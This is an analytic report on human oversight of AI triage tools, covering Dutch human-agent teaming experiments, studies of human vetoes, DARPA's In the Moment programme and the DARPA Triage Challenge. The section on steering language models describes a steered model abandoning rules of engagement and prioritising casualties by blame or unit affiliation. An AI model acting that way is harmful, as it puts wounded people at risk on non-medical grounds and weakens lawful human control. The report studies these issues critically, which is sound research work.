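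An army could repeat the trauma experiment in a peacetime field exercise, with medics treating actors. It could randomly assign the medics to work with no tool, with information alone, or with information and a recommendation. Some of the advice should be wrong in ways that medics could detect by looking at the casualty, such as advice based on a normal pulse reading from a sensor that has slipped off a bleeding man. The researchers could measure how long each casualty waits for the right treatment, and count how often medics ignore good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

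## Experiments on dividing triage between person and machine

In the experiments on advice, a clinician made every decision. A medic with 15 casualties may want a machine to make some of them, and researchers at the Dutch institute TNO have tested this arrangement. Their two studies used versions of the same simulation, in which a hospital emergency unit runs out of beds during a pandemic. In November 2020, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues observed and interviewed seven health professionals for *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021). Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in February 2021 with 21 members of the public, none of whom worked or studied in medicine.

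### One patient, three arrangements

In each round, participants sent each of 16 patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. They had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. New patients kept arriving, and patients who waited got worse and could die. Each patient's card showed symptom severity and fitness, along with age, sex, marital status and profession. The Dutch government had recently prepared rules for rationing intensive care partly on non-medical grounds.

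In an experiment by Van den Bosch and colleagues, every participant worked alone in the first round and then tried three arrangements with a machine. One of the patients was a 62-year-old married nurse with moderate symptoms and low fitness.

When the machine advises, the participant opens a card for each of the 16 patients. The participant sees statistics from earlier patients and a recommendation, such as a ward bed, then decides where to send the patient.

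When the participant and the machine divide the cases, the machine scores the nurse, who is one of the patients. If her score is clear and a bed is free, the machine places her itself. If another patient's score is within half a point of hers, it passes both cases to the participant. If the ward is full and the machine would have to send her home, it alerts the participant, who can take over her case.

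When the machine works alone, the participant influences it only beforehand, by answering questions about which kinds of patient should have priority. The machine factors the answers into its scores and places every patient. The participant can watch it send the nurse home but cannot stop it. The researchers call this "supervised autonomy", but in the terms used earlier the human is off the loop. Neither study tested an arrangement in which the machine decides but a person can step in, which is probably what an army would mean by supervision.

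Each patient's score starts at 1, 2 or 3 for mild, moderate or severe symptoms. The machine then rates fitness, age, profession, sex and marital status from −1 to 1 and adds the average of these ratings to the score. A patient needs at least 3 points for intensive care and 2 for the ward. If a participant favours older people, women, married people and health workers, a nurse scores 2.6 and gets a ward bed, while a single male librarian of 28 with the same symptoms and fitness scores 1.2 and is sent home. The First Geneva Convention would forbid an army from sorting its wounded this way.

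### Three measures of control

Both studies aimed to find out how to measure "meaningful human control", a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. Van den Bosch and colleagues use a definition from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, under which people have such control if the technology demonstrably responds to their moral reasons relevant to the circumstances. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review for a Dutch project on drone swarms, sets out the two conditions behind this definition. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, and "tracing" requires at least one responsible person to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The slipped sensor in the tourniquet example would break the tracking condition, because the ranking no longer responds to the blood under the casualty's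 thigh.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Van der Waa and colleagues accept that a machine acting alone could be under meaningful control if it behaves as people instructed and they feel in control of it. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore measured three things:

- Subjective control: whether participants felt in control and were content with the decisions afterwards.
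- Normative control: whether the decisions followed the triage guidelines.
- Moral control: whether the decisions matched the preferences that the participant had stated beforehand.

All three measures have problems. The questions on felt control covered time pressure, keeping an overview and whether care was well distributed, but not whether participants could change what the machine did. Someone who watches a machine do all the work may feel little time pressure and so appear to be in control.

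An ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience set the guidelines by judging in advance which placements were acceptable for each patient. He didn't know how many beds would be free, so a participant could lose marks for sensibly keeping the last intensive-care bed for a sicker patient. A medic scored this way could likewise lose marks for saving his last unit of blood.

The moral measure failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, it averaged close to zero in every round. The machine working alone scored −0.14, even though its rule contained the participant's own preferences. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the way they asked about those preferences, which prompted little reflection. The arithmetic may also have contributed, since no single preference could change a patient's score by more than a fifth of a point.

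### What happened to the decisions

Across all four rounds, only 54% of decisions followed the guidelines, largely because there were too few beds to follow them for everyone. The table compares each arrangement with the round in which participants worked alone.

| Measure | Machine advises | Cases divided | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the guidelines | More | More, and the most of any round | No significant difference |
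| Simulated patients who survived | More | More | No significant difference (p = 0.06) |
| Felt control | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Moral load (the burden of making hard choices) | No significant difference | No significant difference | Lower |

Advice and dividing the cases both did better than the machine alone on following guidelines and on survival. Dividing the cases did best on following guidelines, while the test statistics suggest that advice did best on survival. The survival figures come from a model of patients' health that the researchers don't claim is medically valid, so they are weak evidence about which arrangement saves more lives.

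Everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement in later rounds may be due to practice. The order of the other three arrangements was random, so practice does not explain the differences between them. However, each arrangement had its own set of 16 patients, and although the researchers tried to make the sets similar, an easier set would make its arrangement look better than it was.

The health professionals liked getting advice best overall, and many changed their minds when it differed from their own view. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten non-experts, who had said where they would send each patient if beds were unlimited.

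Dividing the cases felt faster, but five of the seven professionals found it hard to keep an overview. Each bed the machine filled changed the options for their own patients, so they felt they had to watch its cases as well. The other two relied on the machine and had more time for their own patients. When the machine worked alone, all seven were uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for its decisions. Six liked this arrangement least, and the seventh would accept it only with the power to overrule the machine.

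The professionals also made little use of the machine's explanations, though they later described them as useful. One said of the round in which the machine worked alone, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

### Checking a later summary

Longo summarises the 2025 experiment as suggesting that advice and task delegation "preserve engagement and ethical compliance better than autonomous triage". This summary gets the direction of the result right, but readers could infer more from it than the experiment supports.

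In the experiment, people working alone had the lowest compliance, and the machine alone was not significantly different from them. Compliance was higher than for people alone when the machine advised them or when the work was divided between them. The word "preserve" does not fit these results, because it implies that people comply well on their own and that an autonomous machine reduces compliance.

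The evidence on engagement is weaker. Participants liked the task least when the machine worked alone, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. But their ratings of how much control they felt did not differ significantly between arrangements, even though the paper's abstract reports that participants "were able to exercise more control" when the machine advised them or they divided the work with it. That claim must rest on the guideline scores, which the researchers call a weak measure of control because a team can follow the guidelines by coincidence.

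The experiment tested autonomous triage only in the form of a single scoring rule that nobody could interrupt. It gives no evidence about a better rule, or about a machine whose decisions a person can stop.

### Arrangement, workload or interface?

The machine could have done badly on its own for several reasons, which would call for different remedies. Its guideline score depended on the rule, the patients and the absence of a person. Workload and the interface cannot explain the score, because the participant made no decisions in that round.

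The rule was crude and could send a severely ill patient to a ward even if all three intensive-care beds were empty. For example, if a participant has stated no preferences, a severely ill 65-year-old of average fitness who is not a health worker gets 2.9 points because of the guidelines' small penalty for age, and is therefore given a ward bed. Under the guidelines, this could count as withholding essential care. A better rule might have performed much better without any human help.

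The absence of a person probably mattered too. The machine used the same rule when it shared the cases, but compliance was then much higher. The average gain was about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the individual differences, a very large effect, though the different sets of patients may account for some of it. With a person involved, someone could handle close calls and shortages. The machine's rule could not look ahead, but Van den Bosch and colleagues observed that many participants learned to do so, for example by sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive-care bed free.

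Workload and interface better explain the professionals' discomfort. They complained about the pace and about explanations presented as blocks of text, and several suggested pictures instead. But they also objected to having no power to overrule the machine, which a clearer screen would not have changed. Neither study varied the pace or the display while keeping the same division of triage between person and machine, so we cannot separate these causes any further from their results.

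### A medic with both hands occupied

Some of this carries over to the battlefield. Medics also face more patients than they can treat, new arrivals, and casualties who get worse while they wait. Treating one casualty also uses up supplies that another may need. But the participants only had to read cards and click, whereas a medic also has to treat the casualties. The simulation therefore probably overestimates how well a medic could supervise a machine, and nobody appears to have tested any of these arrangements on people who were also working with their hands.

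In the tourniquet example, suppose the medic is pressing on the dressing on the other casualty's belly wound when the sensors show that the man with the thigh wound is getting worse.

If the machine only advises, it should give its recommendation aloud, because the medic can then shout to another soldier to put a tourniquet on the casualty's thigh. The medic still makes the decision but loses a few seconds. If several casualties get worse at once, he has to listen to and remember several recommendations while treating somebody else.

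Dividing the cases could let the machine deal with the obvious ones while the medic works. In the Dutch experiment, the machine referred decisions to the person when two patients had similar scores or when beds ran out. With that rule, one tourniquet and three casualties, almost every decision would involve a shortage, so the machine would pass most of the work to the medic when he is least able to do it. He could also lose his overview, as the professionals did, and turn to the casualty with the arm wound only to find that the machine has sent the tourniquet elsewhere. Division would work better if the medic chose in advance which decisions to hand over, such as sending a tourniquet to any limb that is bleeding heavily, and the machine announced each one aloud.

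If the machine decides everything, his busy hands cause no delay, but he is unlikely to notice a mistake in time to step in, even if he has the power to. (How willing military medics are to delegate at all is a question for DARPA's In the Moment programme.)

### What a veto is worth

The best evidence on how often people step in when they can comes from simulated firefighting. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, asked 72 people to work with two versions of a rescue robot. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, such as whether to send firefighters into a hot building for an injured victim, on a scale from 0 to 6. One version kept decisions rated up to 3.5 and the other kept those rated up to 5, and both gave the rest to the participant. Participants could take back any decision at any time.

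An earlier survey had suggested that people become uncomfortable with a machine deciding at a level of about 4.2. When the more autonomous robot kept decisions at or above that level, participants took back an average of only 27% of them. Just 53% of participants noticed a difference between the two versions of the robot, although the more autonomous one passed them 19% of decisions and the other passed them 71%.

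The 27% is not a rate of missed errors. The 4.2 threshold reflects comfort rather than correctness, and most participants rescued every victim, so leaving the robot alone may often have been reasonable. Many said they left it alone because they trusted it. A medic treating a casualty would probably intervene less than these participants, who had their hands free and had been told they could intervene.

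It helped somewhat when the robot showed the possible good and bad consequences of each option. Participants then took back more decisions from it, particularly the more sensitive ones. A breakdown of the factors behind the robot's estimate did not have this effect. But descriptions of consequences take time to read, and the Dutch professionals left most explanations unread when patients kept arriving.

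A simple calculation shows how quickly a veto loses its value when nobody has time to use it. Suppose a machine makes 100 triage decisions and gets 20 wrong. A medic who checks a decision in time stops 60% of the wrong ones, but also overrules 10% of the right ones. (These figures are invented.)

| Decisions he checks in time | Errors he stops | Right decisions he spoils | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
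| All 100 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 25 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain could be larger if he checked only the decisions most likely to be wrong. But if the machine were right 90% of the time, checking everything would make the gain negative, because he would prevent six errors and overturn nine correct decisions. The calculation also leaves out the care his own patient loses each time he looks up to check a decision.

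A commentary by researchers at Duke and Erasmus MC, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, lists four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A formal right of veto meets only the third condition. A well-trained medic who is busy dressing a wound may still lack the time to assess the system's output and the ability to intervene.

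Feeling in control is no substitute for these conditions. The professionals who divided cases with the machine all valued being able to overrule its allocation and said that this added to their sense of control. Yet two left patients with the machine without reading the explanations for its decisions, because reading them took too long. One could have overruled the machine but deliberately left patients to it so that they would get care sooner, which was sensible.

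When nobody answers, the machine follows its default, so designers should choose that default separately for each kind of decision. A robot carrying a tourniquet should leave unless someone stops it, because it can easily be recalled on the way and waiting could kill the casualty. A medic's silence should never count as consent to class a casualty as expectant, because the casualty may die as a result before anyone reviews the decision. The casualty should keep his place in the queue until a person has looked at him. For decisions between these extremes, an army could give the veto to someone with free hands, such as a second medic or a medical officer on the radio, provided that person can see enough of the casualty to know when to use it.

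## Letting a machine decide: DARPA's In the Moment programme

A medic who has no time to veto a machine's decision has in effect delegated it without choosing to. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is studying when people would delegate deliberately. Its In the Moment programme tests the hypothesis that people will delegate to a machine that decides as they would when experts disagree and there is no right answer.

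The programme's announcement, DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), adds that uncertain facts, short deadlines and clashing values make such decisions harder still. Developers normally test AI against agreed answers, but these decisions have none. Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, took an alternative from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines experts draw. If it consistently falls within that range, they count the algorithm as comparable to a human. DARPA planned to compare a machine's triage choices with those of trusted medics in the same way.

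The analogy is limited because an organ has an edge even if radiologists cannot see it clearly, so their outlines are all estimates of the same thing. Two medics who disagree about whether to treat an attacker before his victim may agree on every medical fact. Matching a machine to one medic's judgement does not make it more accurate, though that medic may find the machine easier to accept.

The programme set out to measure people's acceptance of algorithmic decisions. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Alignment here means how closely a machine's choices match a particular person's on measured attributes, such as tolerance of risk, regardless of whether those choices are correct.

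DARPA divided the work among several organisations, which it listed in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure people's attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the machines, and CACI runs the evaluation. A University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses advise on ethics, law and policy. Giving the evaluation to a separate company is sensible, although researchers from Kitware and BBN co-authored the main results.

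### Measuring what a medic prefers

Those results appear in slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They use four attributes:

- Merit focus: how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, for example by treating a victim before the attacker.
- Affiliation focus: how far he ranks them by their connection to his own military unit.
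- Personal safety: how far he puts his own safety first when danger threatens during triage.
- Search or stay: how far he would rather look for more casualties than go on treating those he has.

The researchers infer these attributes from a medic's choices in short scenarios that each force a trade-off. In a question on "search or stay", the medic might have almost controlled one man's bleeding when someone else calls out from behind a wall. Going to look would raise the medic's score, and staying would lower it.

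A single answer reveals little about a medic, because some detail of the case may have swayed him. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario. They settled for about 12 per attribute in one trial and six in the next, and fitted a smooth curve to the answers to estimate how likely each kind of choice was. The curve makes people easier to compare but adds no information beyond their answers. Cohn and colleagues also treat the attributes as stable traits, though a medic who answered in a classroom may feel differently about the enemy after a month of fighting. They leave how profiles change over time to later research.

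To compute an alignment score, the researchers compare the medic's curve with the machine's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean of how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, on the usual scale, 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a medic puts his own unit first in 80% of cases, a machine that does so in 70% has a divergence from him of about 0.01, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of about 0.28.

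The team chose distributions after single-number targets had failed. Even machines whose decisions the researchers had designed to perfectly match a single-number target scored only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1.

Distributions also have a weakness, because they record how often someone makes a kind of choice but not in which cases. For example, a medic judging by the wounds might put his own soldier first in cases one and two and the enemy first in cases three and four, while the machine does the reverse. Both favour their own side half the time, so their distributions are identical and the machine looks perfectly aligned, even though it disagrees with the medic in every case.

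### Steering a language model

Kitware's machines are built on large language models. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, in which the researchers told the model in its prompt what kind of decision-maker to be. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", an earlier attribute similar to merit focus. Each prompt defined one attribute and described how a person high or low in it behaves.

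Without such a prompt, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 made the low-attribute choice about 51% of the time. With the prompt, it did so 76% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers sampled five answers under the "low" prompt and five under the opposite one, then counted the second five as votes against the options they favoured. Falcon, another model, hardly improved. These were small models from 2023, and the scenario writers had deliberately made the link between each answer and its attribute obvious. The results therefore show that steering is possible, but not how well it would work in less clear-cut cases.

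A prompt of this kind can ask for "high" or "low" but not for the degree of preference that a particular medic has. Kitware's later method therefore uses the model as a judge of the options and leaves the choice to arithmetic. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, illustrate it with an attack on a remote base. Patient A is a soldier in the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries. Patient B is an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the left thigh. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and others neutrally. The machine proceeds in four steps:

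1. The model receives the case, a definition of the attribute (then called ingroup bias, now affiliation focus) and some similar cases that people have already scored.
2. It scores each option from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses that attribute. Treating A scores 100 and treating B scores 0.
3. A short program compares the scores with the medic's target. If his target is 90, treating A is 10 points away and treating B is 90 points away, so the machine treats A.
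4. The model supplies a reason, which is that Patient A has the closer group affiliation.

With a target of 20, the distances would be 80 and 20, and the model would treat B. The arithmetic doesn't account for which wound is more likely to kill. Without steering, the model had treated the enemy and cited the rules of engagement, so in this example steering made it break rules it had otherwise followed.

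The machine would score higher for treating A. In this version, the alignment score is 1 minus the gap between the target and the average value of the machine's choices. The researchers had labelled treating A as 100 and treating B as 10, which become 1.0 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a target of 0.90, treating A therefore scores 0.90 and treating B scores 0.20. Adams and colleagues report that steering raised the average alignment score by 31% over a full set of scenarios.

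A real medic has several preferences at once. To account for them together, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, treat the scores as coordinates and choose the option with the shortest straight-line distance to the medic's position. They tested the method on moral questions from Reddit and on ratings of chatbot replies, not on triage. The largest model they tried picked the option nearest the target 59% of the time on the first set and 68% on the second, where random choice between two replies would give 50%. The figures for simple prompting were 55% and 57%. McVay and colleagues report that a steered machine aligned better than an unsteered one on each of the four triage attributes, and also when steered towards all four at once using profiles of real participants.

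Models come from their developers leaning towards answers that express care, fairness and similar values, and *Steerable Pluralism* reports that a model struggled to comply when prompted to aim low on all of them. The scoring method aimed low almost as accurately as it aimed high, because the model no longer made the choice itself. Adams and colleagues count this as a reduction in bias, which it is for a tool meant to represent any user faithfully. But in a triage tool, the same lean might be the last thing keeping the machine neutral between a comrade and an enemy. The researchers acknowledge that malevolent users could apply similar methods.

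### What the American medics chose

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, and analysed data from 64 of them. Fifty-two of the 75 were combat medics, and most of the rest were nurses, physician assistants or emergency technicians. The sample is a strength of the study, because most of the oversight experiments described so far used hospital doctors or members of the public.

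Each participant first answered the scenario questions. The researchers then chose a machine steered to the profile most like the participant's, another steered to the profile least like it, and an unsteered baseline. Participants saw each one's decisions, rated how much they trusted it, and had to say which one they would rather delegate to.

Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22 when the machines matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. Squaring these correlations shows that alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest came from something else, such as how trusting a person is in general or how sensible the decisions looked. The design should also have made the link look stronger than it would be in everyday use, because it compared each participant's closest match with the furthest one, and two ordinary colleagues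 would differ by less.

The forced choices look far more decisive, with participants preferring the aligned machine to the baseline in 85% of them. The odds of choosing it were 2.75 times as high for each one-unit rise in alignment, but McVay and colleagues do not define the unit, so this figure is hard to put in everyday terms.

A weak correlation is compatible with an 85% preference because a forced choice records which option someone prefers, but not how strongly. A medic who would rate his trust in one machine at 3.2 out of 5 and in the other at 3.0 will pick the first every time, even if he doesn't trust either very much.

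All this depends on whether answers to written questions reflect what a medic would do with casualties in front of him. To check, the researchers put participants into a virtual-reality scene where they could move about and treat people in any order. McVay and colleagues report that the written assessment predicted the order of treatment, decisions on evacuation, how participants tagged casualties, and behaviour related to proximity and to sudden threats, but they do not give the size of these effects. Large effects would suggest that the questionnaire captures how a medic acts, but if they are as small as the correlation with trust, a machine built from his answers would often act differently from him.

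### Failed predictions and an unfinished trial

In an earlier trial by Cohn and colleagues, alignment did not significantly predict trust on either of two other attributes: how far machines prioritised saving the most lives, and how far they prioritised patients likely to recover a good quality of life. Thirty-two military medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics judged the machines. The team suspected that it had asked too few questions and that the scenarios were unclear.

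For the next trial, the researchers cut the scenarios down and added a standard score of how badly each casualty was hurt. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. They then developed a new way to measure people's attributes, applied it to the same data, and found the expected link for both.

Each of these changes has a plausible reason, and scientists routinely fix poor measures. But a team that keeps adjusting its method until the expected result appears will sometimes find it by chance. The rescored result is therefore weaker evidence than the later study by McVay and colleagues, which used new participants. A separate journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), reports the same relationship.

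People without medical knowledge also trust a decision-maker more when it agrees with them, even though they cannot judge whether a treatment is medically sound. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians recruited online. Each participant then saw an artificial decision-maker make either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlations were 0.15 in one group and 0.22 in the other, close to the figure for the medics.

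Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw reasons for the decisions. Explanations had no statistically significant effect, either alone or in combination with whether the participant agreed with the machine. The analysis therefore does not support their conclusion that explanations helped most when the participant already agreed.

Britain ran its own version in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a government research body, describes it in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Researchers measured participants' preferences on four attributes (merit, affiliation, quality of life and the number of lives saved), first on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. They used AI to play a lead medic who either shared those preferences or did not, and asked participants whether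 they would trust the medic enough to delegate to him. They revealed that the medic was an AI only after the exercise.

Dstl gave no results when it published this account in March 2026, and Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that analysis was continuing. The British trial would be a useful check on the American one because it used different soldiers and a partly different set of attributes, and a null result would be as informative as a positive one.

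### From preferring a machine to giving up the decision

In that comparison, the American medics had to pick one of two machines, even if they thought both were dangerous. They could not choose to make the decision themselves, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how many would have preferred to. If military medics are as uneasy about a machine working alone as the Dutch health professionals were, they could prefer the aligned machine almost every time and still refuse to use it.

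One of the programme's own accounts does not make this distinction. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the second phase's target as raising people's preference for aligned machines over baseline ones from 60% to 85%, which the American result matches. But Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the target as raising "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60% to 85%. The second version implies that medics were already handing over most of their decisions.

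Hiding the machine's identity creates another gap. DARPA planned from the start to present human and algorithmic decisions without labels, and Cohn and colleagues did so. This suits a study of alignment because it keeps people's general feelings about AI out of the ratings, but a medic in the field will know that he is delegating to a machine. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI. The British participants thought they were judging a fellow medic, so their answers will show whom they would trust as a colleague. The trial would need a second group, told in advance when they were judging a machine, to show whether people would still trust it.

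Even complete trust in a machine would not make delegation wise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* recommends weighing how well the machine's values match one's own, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions it can take. Trusting a machine with whatever problem arises requires a nearly perfect match in values and complete confidence in its beliefs, which the paper says people can rarely have. In the Moment has concentrated on the match in values.

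The slipped sensor shows why the second matters. Even a machine with exactly the same preferences as the medic would send the tourniquet to the wrong man, because its information would be wrong.

Alignment could make such an error harder to catch. A medic who has watched a machine make the choices he would have made has less reason to check the next one, even though agreement about whom to favour does not show that its readings are correct. Turek hopes the alignment score will help to establish "appropriate trust", but trust is appropriate only if it also falls when the machine is unreliable. The published trials do not test this. A better trial would tell medics that they are dealing with a machine, let them keep the decision, and vary alignment and accuracy separately, so that some machines prioritise casualties as the medic would but misread the injuries, while others read the injuries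 well but prioritise differently. If medics gave more decisions to the first kind than to the second, alignment would be making triage worse.

### Which cases really lack a right answer

In response to the point about accuracy, the programme says it deals only with cases where no choice is correct. If competent medics would split evenly over the same two patients, it makes little sense to call either choice an error. The medic's preferences are then a reasonable basis for the decision, since he would have used them himself and will have to live with the result.

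This argument is a good one for search-or-stay decisions, because nobody can know whether more casualties lie behind the wall, and experienced medics may reasonably weigh the man in front of them differently against the ones they might find. It is also a fair one for decisions about personal safety, because the law leaves a medic some room to judge how much risk to run. But delegating that judgement would be strange, because a machine would then decide when he should stay under fire.

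The argument mostly fails for merit and affiliation, because the laws of war allow only medical reasons to decide who goes first, even when medics disagree. The scenario about the attack on the base stated the neutral rule. In another of Adams and colleagues' examples, a man who set off a bomb has massive bleeding from the abdomen, and one of his victims has moderate bleeding from the arm. The unsteered machine treats the bomber because his wound is more urgent. The machine steered towards a high merit focus treats the victim because the bomber "intentionally caused harm to others". In a similar example in *ALIGN* (2025), a thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him, and steering again puts the thief second.

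These choices are unlawful because of the reason behind them. A medic with no blood to transfuse and no surgeon within reach might judge that the bomber will die whatever he does, and treat the arm injury first on medical grounds. A machine that made the same choice because the bomber was to blame would be scored as a perfect match for the medic on that case, since the score compares only their choices, not their reasons.

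Dstl describes affiliation more carefully, as a preference for someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable. This does less harm, since someone has to be treated first in a tie. But belonging to a unit is still not a medical reason, and a preference that a human applies occasionally becomes a policy once software applies it to every tie. Breaking ties by distance would be safer, since the nearest casualty can get help soonest.

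In the example of three casualties and one tourniquet, a machine with an affiliation target of 90 sends the tourniquet to the shouting man with the arm wound if he belongs to the medic's unit and the quiet man with the thigh wound is a prisoner. The medic might also have been inclined to favour his own unit, but resisted when he saw the blood. A machine that copies his questionnaire answers reproduces that inclination without his ability to overrule it.

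Some of the programme's researchers recognise the problem. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation can amplify individual bias, for example by giving low priority to severely disabled patients when the user cares strongly about quality of life. They want such systems to complement standard medical doctrine rather than override it. There is also a sound research reason to include the forbidden attributes, because testing whether preferences can be measured and copied requires scenarios on which people differ. An army could also use measurements of affiliation bias to train its medics to avoid it.

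Setting every machine's affiliation target to zero could make the machines favour the enemy. If treating the comrade scores 100 and treating the enemy scores 0, a target of zero selects the enemy even when the comrade is closer to death. Neutrality requires ignoring affiliation, so a machine would need a separate rule that removes any option that passes over a more urgent casualty for a non-medical reason. It could then use the medic's preferences only to choose among the remaining options.

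Armies can also choose whose preferences a machine copies. The American study matched machines to the people judging them, but Dstl imagines "the decision-making principles of an experienced medic" guiding others. Copying an expert might spread expertise as well as make medics comfortable with the machine, though a novice may trust it less because its decisions differ from his own. McVay and colleagues mention a third possibility for future work, in which a system acts as the patient's advocate and brings his priorities into medical decisions. That is hard to arrange for an unconscious stranger, but he has the most to lose from the decision. If every medic carries a machine tuned to himself, two soldiers with the same wound could be prioritised differently depending on who found them. That already happens with human medics, and standard triage rules exist partly to limit it.

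An army could instead give every machine the same published priority. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examines written emergency cases and argues that much unsafe behaviour arises because nobody has told the model how to weigh a missed emergency against a false alarm. On one set of cases, GPT-5-mini identified 42% of the emergencies and sent 8% of the others for emergency care. Plain-language instructions about the relative seriousness of the two errors moved capable models towards the stated priority. A committee like CoTCCC could debate such an instruction publicly and change it when supplies run short. The instruction would apply the same standard to the bomber and his victim, though it would not settle whether to search or stay.

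### Basic research, with the human off the loop

The other defence of the programme is that it is basic research. Dstl calls it a "fundamental research program", and DARPA has said that the technology, if it succeeds, would inform later operational systems. No unit has an In the Moment machine, the casualties are imaginary, and a team of ethics advisers has been involved from the start. It would be unfair to judge a method still in the laboratory as if an army were about to issue it.

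Still, the programme was meant for operational use from the start. DARPA's call for proposals asked for research to support "building, evaluating, and fielding" algorithms that could take over decisions with the human off the loop, and named combat triage as an example. In 2023 Turek expected the advances to support both full automation and systems that a person could override. Research with that aim must eventually show that the machines are medically competent and that their choices are lawful, which cannot be shown by measuring trust.

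Smith and colleagues give the main reason for wanting people off the loop: some decisions must be made within seconds, and human review would delay them unacceptably. Sending a tourniquet to a man who is bleeding to death is that urgent, but it has a right answer, so the machine needs accurate readings rather than a copy of the medic's values. Whether to stop treating one patient and look for others does depend on values, but a medic can often answer as soon as they hear the question. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a human and also have no right answer, but they are probably a small part of triage, and the programme has not shown how common they are.

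According to Kitware, the second phase began in April 2025 and focuses on delegation with the human off the loop. DARPA had planned to spend that phase on mass-casualty events but has since extended the work to cyber defence, where a machine must balance keeping data secret, unaltered and available. Disconnecting a server, for example, may stop an intruder from copying its files but also cuts off everyone who needs them. Kitware is testing autonomous agents on such problems in simulated networks.

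The case for leaving people out is stronger in network defence. An attack can spread through a network faster than anyone can read an alert, and an administrator can reconnect a server that the machine shut down by mistake. But researchers must also start their measurements again, because they cannot infer a network defender's attitude to secrecy from whether he would treat a bomber before the bomber's victim.

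## Robots that reach the wounded first: the DARPA Triage Challenge

In the Moment's machines choose between casualties whose injuries somebody has already described. The DARPA Triage Challenge, another of the agency's programmes, concerns how a machine could get that information. Between November 2023 and November 2026, teams competed for prizes by building machines that find casualties, assess them and predict what treatment they will need. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor and retired Army colonel who manages the programme, calls today's triage methods "time consuming and fragile" in a DARPA announcement (2025).

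### One track for robots and one for patient data

In the Systems track, drones and ground robots search a mock disaster site for actors and manikins with simulated injuries. The machines carry cameras, radar, microphones and other sensors, and may not touch anyone. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), ground robots must stay at least two metres from a casualty, and drones between one and ten metres away, depending on their weight. Their reports are meant to help medics decide whom to examine by hand first.

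In the Data track, which has no robots, teams write algorithms that read the records of real trauma patients and predict who will need a life-saving intervention. According to *DARPA Triage Challenge* (Pamplin, 2026), the algorithms use the first few minutes of data to predict interventions up to four hours after hospital admission. Each prediction must come at least five minutes before the intervention.

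Pamplin reports the 2025 results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of an algorithm's accuracy among patients who need an intervention and its accuracy among patients who don't. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows how many of the nine teams passed 70% and 80% with vital signs alone and with fuller records that included injuries, laboratory tests and medicines.

| Intervention | Vital signs: above 70% | Vital signs: above 80% | Fuller records: above 70% | Fuller records: above 80% |
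|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Airway and breathing | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment for brain injury | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Damage-control procedures | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Chest decompression | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bleeding control | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

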